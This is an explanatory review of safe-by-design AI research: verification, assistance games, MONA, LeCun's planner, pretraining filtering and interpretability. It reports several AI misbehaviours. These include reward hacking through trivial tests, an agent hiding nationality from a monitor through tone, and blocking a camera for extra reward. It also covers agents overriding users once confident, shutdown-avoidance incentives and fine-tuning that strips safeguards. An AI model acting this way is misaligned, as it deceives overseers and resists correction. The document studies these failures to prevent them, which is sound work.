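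Claude's proofs also rely on a world model, here of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover faults in a real chip or parts of a library that the test programs never use. They also don't show that a library's results are correct, since it could miscalculate the interest on every loan without crashing. The seL4 proof did show that the kernel meets its specification. Comparing 123 libraries with one kernel therefore exaggerates the progress, although the progress is still enormous.

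AI is well suited to this work because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a proof checker will reject any nonsense a language model makes up. The other two parts were also fairly easy to supply, because engineers designed the processor to follow exact rules and "does not crash" means much the same for every program.

Nothing comparable exists for a model of society. If an AI wrote a model of how voters react to a rumour, no program could check whether it was correct. Wrong assumptions can even make a proof easier, as ignoring exercise does for the insulin proof. An AI rewarded for finishing proofs might learn to leave out such complications. Ammann expects that as proofs grow, people will have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, so her programme is also funding tools to help people audit them.

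Even among computers, harm to others is hard to rule out. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* contrasted proving that a program does what its author wants, which is within reach, with proving that it never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The second proof would require a model of every other system the program might contact.

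### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs about symbols won't give strong guarantees about the physical world, least of all against the most serious AI threats. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of that risk.

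Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model needs to be sound, not complete, meaning that everything it states must be true but it can leave much unstated. The insulin model does this by giving a range for the drug's effect. Ranges also help with Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting conditions. He mentions a Google project that took years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain, but a model that states only limits doesn't need that much detail.

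Ammann is right about this in principle, but a sound model may be so cautious that the verifier can approve nothing useful, as with the pump that allowed for too much exercise. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing all the ways a person might behave and proving safety for each. That could work for a pedestrian, whose running speed is limited, but it is much less promising for a voter or an employee, because the list would have to include almost anything.

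Their disagreement is most concrete on DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for a system that can verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

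Ammann proposes a narrower test. To show that a virus can't infect people, biologists could check whether any pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells would let it in. This is a far smaller problem than simulating a body, but a single wrong prediction could let a dangerous virus through. The test would also block some useful gene therapies and miss one of Dickson's cases, in which someone inserts the sequence directly into a person's DNA. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals like these require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann agrees that her plan is beyond current abilities, but expects AI to speed up the work.

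Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson expected it to be good at proofs but not at models or specifications, at least until superintelligence arrived, when it would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples while people audit the results. The proofs of 2026 don't settle this, since both expected AI to get better at proofs.

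Dickson also asks how the buyer of a certified DNA synthesiser could know that the machine they received matches the one described in the proof. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, so the buyer would have to trust that hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention attackers who broke into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips.

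Otherwise, Dickson and Ammann disagree less than they seem to. Dickson criticises claims that proofs can bring failure rates down to zero. Ammann says she isn't promising that, and that a proven 1% limit on the failure rate would also be a guarantee. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for electricity grids and supply chains, which people understand well. Dickson expects verified code to be valuable in power plants and water treatment. ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity directs its funding to an area where they largely agree.

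They still disagree about how much this would reduce the danger from advanced AI. Ammann argues that secure infrastructure would give a hostile AI, or a person using one, fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work, and he thinks building it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The commenter who asked about psychology also wanted to know what share of economically valuable work people could restrict to provable tasks. Ammann's article gives no figure. If the share is small, guaranteed safe AI could protect the grid while the most capable systems kept running without guarantees.

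### Can anyone write down what harm is?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as a system's work becomes more open-ended. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so defining harm requires a detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would instead require someone to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether advice is harmful in borderline cases.

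Designers often use something measurable in place of harm. This can fail once a system optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, a hospital's AI that has to keep readmissions low could turn sick people away. The specification can instead be learned from human choices, but many different sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

Bengio goes further in the 80,000 Hours interview, objecting that no formula can capture harm to people. He prefers a description in ordinary language, interpreted by a neural network, which is only a level 2 specification out of 7 on the scale he helped publish in 2024. This description covers far more kinds of harm than a formula would, but he gives up a definition that anyone can check.

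The objection is too strong as a general claim. "Glucose below 4" is a formula, and it describes a serious harm to a person quite well. Doctors had already established which number matters and why, and the pump can do only one thing. The objection is much more convincing for an AI agent that writes emails, hires staff and moves money. Such an agent could hurt people in thousands of ways, and its designers would have to think of each one in advance or find a definition that covers them all. Proofs could still rule out particular harms, such as spending above a cap.

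### A cryptographer's approach

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hopes to find better definitions. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, also worked with Ball and Gluch on their impossibility proofs about filters.

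RESI takes modern cryptography as its example. Designers of early codes patched them whenever somebody broke them, much as AI developers now patch their models. Cryptographers made progress by first defining security. Under one standard definition, an attacker who chooses two messages and sees one of them encrypted must be able to do little better than guess which one it is. The designers then prove that anyone who could do much better could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice. The proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the problem is that hard and the attack fits the definition.

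RESI aims to define safety goals in the same way, build mechanisms that meet them under stated assumptions, and prove which goals are impossible. It also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine components, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, two insulin pumps that each obey the rule but don't count each other's doses could give a patient twice the safe amount.

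The comparison with cryptography is encouraging in one way, because secrecy was also once a vague idea and the definition that worked was not obvious. But a definition of harm has to account for what a message says and what its reader will do with it, which the definition of a secure code can ignore. RESI may therefore do better with narrower goals, such as proving that an AI did the calculation it was asked to do. It has not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups.

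## Agents with different objectives

Designers who can't write down everything people want can instead build an agent that treats its goal as unknown and learns about it from the person it works for, an arrangement called an assistance game. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, keeps the same goal but doesn't credit an agent's step with what happens later. Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI uses a learned world model to plan actions that meet objectives fixed by its engineers. All of these systems act, so they could do the work that a Predictor can't do alone.

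### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who share one reward. The reward depends on the person's goal, θ, which the person knows and the assistant doesn't. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, have the assistant maximise

J = E[R(s₁, h₁, a₁; θ) + γR(s₂, h₂, a₂; θ) + …]

where s is the situation at each step, h is what the person does, a is what the assistant does, and γ makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the goals the person might have, weighted by their probability.

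An assistant with this objective can gain by asking a question or watching the person, because both help it work out the goal. It gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on θ regardless of what the person believes. Training on human feedback, by contrast, rewards answers that convince the rater. Stuart Russell, a co-author of "AssistanceZero", argued in 2019 that assistance games could be the core of a method for controlling superintelligent AI.

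### When is it worth deferring?

Suppose an agent is about to delete some photos that look like duplicates. Deleting them is worth +10 if the user wants them gone and −10 if she doesn't, and the agent gives a 60% chance that she does. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent deletes the photos at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Alternatively, it can show her the plan and let her switch it off. If she always decides correctly, she allows the deletion when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −10:

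0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more, so the agent has a reason to leave its off switch working, even without a rule about off switches. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced this kind of case in 2016 as the off-switch game.

But people make mistakes. If the user decides wrongly 40% of the time, she allows 60% of the good deletions and 40% of the bad ones:

0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−10) = 2

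Deferring is now worth no more than acting, and if the user made more mistakes, the agent would do better to ignore her. In general, if the action is good with probability p and the user's error rate is e, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better when e is below 1 − p, so the user's error rate must be lower than the probability that the agent's action is bad.

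| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

The main objection to assistance games, which follows from the table, is that the agent has less reason to defer as it learns about the user and becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, it would override a user who is right 95% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference.

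Defenders can reply that an agent that knows what somebody wants should go ahead, just as a lift shouldn't stop whenever a toddler presses the buttons. That is fair if the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose, though, that the user keeps near-identical photos because she has edited some of them, and the agent's list of possible goals doesn't include keeping edited versions. More evidence will then make the agent more confident in one of the wrong goals. It could also misread her behaviour, for instance by taking silence as consent.

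The safety of an assistance game therefore depends on whether the agent's list of possible goals includes the right one and whether its model of how people act on their goals is accurate. A designer could also cap the agent's confidence at, say, 90%, but the cap would then provide the safety that the agent's uncertainty was supposed to provide.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts building, and the assistant has to help without seeing the blueprint. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The pair gains a point for each block placed or removed correctly and loses a point for each one placed or removed incorrectly.

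PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

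AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. During training, a tree search uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The search is based on the one in AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess.

The assistant trained with a simulated person, so its training depended heavily on how realistic that person was. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of a house. A simulated builder that only maximised the reward had finished 79%, and one that only imitated the recordings had finished 9%. A builder that combined imitation with planning had finished 26%, so the researchers used it.

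| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero could work out the mistake and remove the other misplaced blocks.

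The experiment counters the objection that assistance games with a realistic number of goals are too hard to compute. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because it didn't test whether the assistant would let people switch it off, and the assistant had little to gain from deceiving them in the game. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full training on human feedback, which is hard to adapt to the game.

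This Minecraft assistant seems to be the largest system anyone has trained in an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe how to train a language model this way. The assistant's actions would be chat messages, a second model would play a user with a task in mind, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would still mark down an assistant that fooled the user. But the assistant would then be trained on the judge's opinion instead of the true goal, and it might learn to please the judge, as the o3 checkpoints learned to favour their grader. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as the goal, which would be harder to fool but would still miss whatever nobody thought to test.

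### MONA: approval without outcomes

Reward hacking is harder to spot when it takes several steps. An agent could write easy tests for its own code and then write bad code that passes them. Each step looks acceptable, and the trick works only when the two are combined. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent such tricks even when nobody can recognise them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the training works like this:

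1. The agent takes one step, such as writing the tests.
2. An overseer scores the step on its immediate result and on how useful it is likely to be later. The overseer may be a person, an AI model or even a whole research team, but must not use what actually happened afterwards.
3. Training makes high-scoring steps more likely, counting only the score for that step.
4. The agent takes its next step, and the process repeats.

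The difference lies in how much credit a step receives:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i, and approvalᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 1 for correctness, and that the agent's code later passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. If later rewards count in full (γ = 1), ordinary reinforcement learning gives the thorough tests a total reward of 1.6 and the trivial ones 2, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA gives both 1, plus whatever the overseer adds for usefulness, so the agent gains nothing from writing tests that are easy to pass, even if the overseer has never thought of that trick.

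Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentive ends with the current step. The design's safety depends on that limit and on the overseer's ability to judge single steps. MONA doesn't prevent flattery, because the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. It also doesn't prevent an agent from writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test, because that takes only one step.

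### Easy tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

The first experiment used the programming task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a problem and then the code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same correct output. It earned high scores, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned lower scores for its tests but wrote better code.

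The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. They think this affected the training in subtle ways, so the result might differ for a model that starts out trying to write good code.

In the second experiment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Discrimination was rewarded because, in the invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent never named a nationality but learned to convey it through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the agent wrote favourably of a low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote a warning that the margin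 was extremely low.

The MONA agent ignored nationality and made decisions about as well as possible without it. It did lose performance here, because the other agent's decisions were more accurate, but the designers didn't want the extra accuracy that came from using nationality.

The researchers present the loan task as a case of an agent learning to evade a monitor, since a second model penalised any mention of nationality. But they once reversed the penalty by accident, so that the monitor rewarded such mentions, and the agent still hid the nationality. They suspect the model already tended not to mention it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages, but it is poor evidence that the monitor caused them.

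The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and earned rewards for pushing in both. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended, and so missed the second reward. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent did the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, and it blocked the camera only when it planned further ahead than that.

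A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, did not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The researchers expected ordinary training to make the agents collude, but neither ordinary training nor MONA led to lasting collusion.

MONA's results depend heavily on how the overseer makes the forecasts. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave the agent's summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of the copy's decision as the approval score. The agent soon learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary. Developers who want to use MONA would therefore have to avoid an easy way to get scores, which is to run the task to the end and use the outcome.

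### What MONA gives up

The main objection to MONA is that an agent that does only what its overseer expects to work can't make discoveries that surprise the overseer. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move.

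The MONA paper responds that winning at Go has an exact definition, so a surprising strategy that wins must be good. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which. The paper also proves that MONA can improve on human experts. If the approval score equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after each step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it compares all the possible steps and takes the best one.

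Another objection is that a model may have learned unwanted aims elsewhere, such as from human text. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA removes only one incentive and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. MONA also gives no protection if a single step can cause a disaster, so a developer has to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. An overseer can check one computer command much more easily than an afternoon's work, but checking every command costs more.

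MONA has been easier to try than most safe-by-design proposals because it works on already pretrained models, but its largest published test used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems available at the time, whose risks they considered limited. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents make that advice seem outdated for agents that can reach other people's computers, although nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the break-ins.

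### LeCun's planner

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence on their own, and he wants to replace them with systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, sets out the planning loop. For a robot that clears a dinner table, it would work as follows:

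1. A perception module turns the camera images into a compact description of the current state, s₀.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow, s₁ to s_T.
3. A task cost, C, measures how far the last state is from a clear table. Guardrail costs, G, penalise danger in every state along the way.
4. The planner changes the actions to make the total cost as low as it can. The robot starts on the plan, observes the result and plans again.

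The total to minimise is

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T)

Engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, to run machinery. LeCun's version would learn its world model from data such as video, and would use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted result. For long tasks, it would use planners at several levels, each with its own guardrails. On a trip from New York to Paris, the top planner would set the goal of getting to the airport, and a lower one would work out how to reach the street and find a taxi.

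The design's safety depends on the guardrail costs and on the world model that predicts when they apply. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the most basic costs are hard-wired, so training can't change them, while a separate module, the critic, learns to predict their future values.

Suppose the robot is carrying knives to the kitchen. The short route has a task cost of 20 but passes close to a toddler, which adds a guardrail cost of 100. A longer route has a task cost of 35 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the longer route because its total cost is 35, compared with 120 for the short one. It needs no training on toddlers and knives together, as long as the world model predicts that the short route passes close to the child.

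### Where the plan can fail

If the toddler is behind a chair and the world model stops tracking her, the short route appears to cost 20 and the robot takes it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a similar case with a hidden obstacle. It adds that planning makes such errors worse, because it favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. For example, if ten routes all have a true cost of 40 but the model's estimates range from 20 to 60, the planner will choose the one estimated at 20.

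Errors also build up over a long plan, such as a year of insulin doses. LeCun makes the same argument against language models. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a 0.1% chance of taking an answer off course, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37% chance of being correct. This assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but Claude's long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that models now can, at least with a proof checker. A world model that predicts 1,000 steps ahead has the same problem. Replanning after each action helps, unless the first action has already done the harm.

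LeCun's preferred kind of world model, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compact description of the future instead of every pixel. This saves a lot of computing because the model ignores details it can't predict, such as the flicker of a candle. But Wang and colleagues point out that a description can contain everything a task requires and still lack something that matters for safety. It might leave out a toddler's next move, which is also hard to predict, and a guardrail cost can't penalise a danger that the description leaves out.

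The cost functions can also be wrong. If the longer route had a task cost of 150, the robot would walk past the toddler, because that route has a cost of only 120. A strict ban would prevent this, but might leave the robot with no acceptable plan. Goodhart's law also applies. If engineers measure a child's distress by the sound of crying, closing the nursery door will lower the measurement without helping the child. A neural network might recognise distress better, but freezing its weights would also preserve its mistakes, and the planner would search for plans that exploit them. Guaranteed safe AI would at least require a proof that a plan stays within the limits, whereas LeCun's loop only looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

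A fixed objective also removes the reason to defer in the off-switch game. An agent with no doubt about its goal may learn something about the world when a person reaches for the switch, but it learns nothing about what it should aim for. Meta AI's description of the hard-wired costs includes damage to the agent, which would give the planner a reason to avoid anyone who might dismantle it. The engineers would have to add a cost for resisting shutdown and define it correctly.

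LeCun thinks good engineering can prevent such failures. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blames the 2026 break-ins on poor oversight and leaky sandboxes (the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents), and says that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

Better sandboxes would probably have prevented some of the break-ins. But if the agents did exactly what people asked and still caused harm, the instructions were wrong or incomplete, and a fixed cost function could be too. LeCun's design makes this problem easier to work on because the cost function is a separate part of the system that engineers can find and test.

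### AMI Labs and the latest tests

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company developing these ideas. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), in June it had about a dozen employees and no product, though it had raised $1.03 billion. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* puts a saleable product about five years away. On its website, AMI Labs promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and lists factories, robotics and healthcare among its markets. Its first partner is Nabla, a French company whose software writes up doctors' conversations with patients.

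The planning loop is improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns to predict states and propose actions at the same time. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long ones, and it planned 32 times faster. It can also act without planning, and it performs about as well as established methods at copying demonstrations, both in simulation and on physical robots. But the guardrail costs in LeCun's design apply during planning, so they would not constrain a robot that acts without it.

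LeCun and colleagues at New York University have also worked on world models that adjust when something unexpected happens, such as an object weighing less than predicted, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026). This should reduce errors in the world model, but it could create new ones in the guardrails if a fixed cost function has to evaluate descriptions from a world model that keeps changing.

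Nobody seems to have built the complete design, with a general world model and guardrails at every level. The largest tests so far cover parts of it, on single robots and in simulations. LeWAM's success rates measure how often the system completed its task, safely or not.

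## Safety built in during pretraining

Scientist AI, guaranteed safe AI and LeCun's planner would each replace a large part of the current training recipe. A developer can also keep most of the recipe and change only the base model, the model produced by pretraining. Some researchers do this by changing the text the model learns from, and others by changing the network so that people can understand how it works.

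### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The simplest change is to remove dangerous text before the model sees it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter for text related to biological weapons has two stages:

1. A program checks every document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of them to need a closer look.
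2. A small language model reads the rest and removes the documents it rates as dangerous.

Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the second stage used less than 1% of the computing that training needed. For most of the data, the team removed everything the first stage had flagged. That was about 8% of the documents, including many the second stage would have let through.

Measuring what a model doesn't know is hard. The standard multiple-choice test asks about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, and always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and the team found no loss on unrelated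 subjects.

Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Fine-tuning usually removed earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material, was much easier to undo, since fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text was enough to remove it.

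Still, the attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training and took 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text would be harder, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The filter also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. An agent that can search the web could find much of what the filter removed, although a user who can find the same text needs the agent less. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even make use of this weakness by giving vetted researchers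 access to a database of the missing material.

Filtering is therefore safe by design against this one hazard at most, and it does not change the model's implicit goals. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. Small models are bad at that, but a frontier model might reconstruct some of the facts from ordinary biology.

### Bad behaviour is harder to filter out

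Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to prevent harmful behaviour in general. They scored web documents for harm and used the results to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Besides filtering, they made three changes to the data:

- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote harmful text to explain what was wrong with it, producing 100 billion tokens. The caption of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. (Contextualization, by contrast, records who said something and adds no moral.)
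- **Refusals.** The worst documents became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why. Some of these then became articles with a moral lesson.
- **Tags.** A special tag marked harmful passages. When SafeLM writes, a search steers it away from continuations after which it would expect the tag.

Together, these measures cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. SafeLM's scores on standard ability tests did not fall, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests.

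When O'Brien and colleagues tested the models themselves, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. A few well-chosen examples in the prompt could also get round the filtered models' safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects knowledge and behaviour differently. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a model trained without them doesn't learn it. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any part of its training data. A model may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

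This explanation fits the results, though nobody has tested it directly. It also suggests that SafeLM is only partly safe by design. Much of its safety comes from refusal training done earlier than usual, and the search avoids tagged text that the model can still produce.

### What a model reads about AI

Pretraining data includes text about AI, such as novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on such text makes it behave like the AIs described there.

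The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful but tempting one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. For two of the models, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems in similar situations behave either well or badly. They wrote no documents for about a third of the questions, to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

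| What the base model read about AI | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the one trained on ordinary text was not far from chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good examples help than that the internet makes models malicious. The last column is the most informative because the score fell from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. The questions in the other column had about 2,800 matching documents each, so a good score there could partly reflect practice.

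The effect also lasted through later training. The models had the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferences, and were tested with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, which supports the idea that models can learn what to avoid from bad examples.

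Adopting the method takes little compute. Each full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, but Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, so a developer could try it on an existing base model. The method lowered the average score across seven benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points.

It's less clear how well the effect would carry over to an AI agent. A multiple-choice answer shows which of two listed actions the model picks, but an agent doing a long task gets no such list. The later training also included no reinforcement learning on tasks, the kind that made OpenAI's o3 checkpoints focus more on their grader. Developers using this method still train the model by imitation, which Bengio objects to, but try to choose which goals it learns. That seems well worth 1% of the training data, but nothing guarantees that the model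 learns the intended goals.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

If people could understand what happens inside a network, they could look for unwanted goals directly. Interpretability researchers have tried for years to reach that understanding of ordinary networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult and would no longer be the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar change in his team,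 which now tests its methods on practical safety problems in current models.

One likely reason for the difficulty is superposition. A network seems to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them and each weight serves several purposes. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that two autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different sets of concepts in the same model, which makes it hard to know which set, if either, the model uses.

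### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to keep unrelated calculations from getting tangled together during training. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually increased the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in dozens of unrelated calculations.

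They then looked for circuits, the smallest parts of the network that could do a given task. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit has nine connections and works like this:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
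2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head (a part that copies information between positions) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Studying a model's circuits can reveal a fault before anyone observes it in the model's output. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and when they tested one, the model closed it wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

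*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be understood individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

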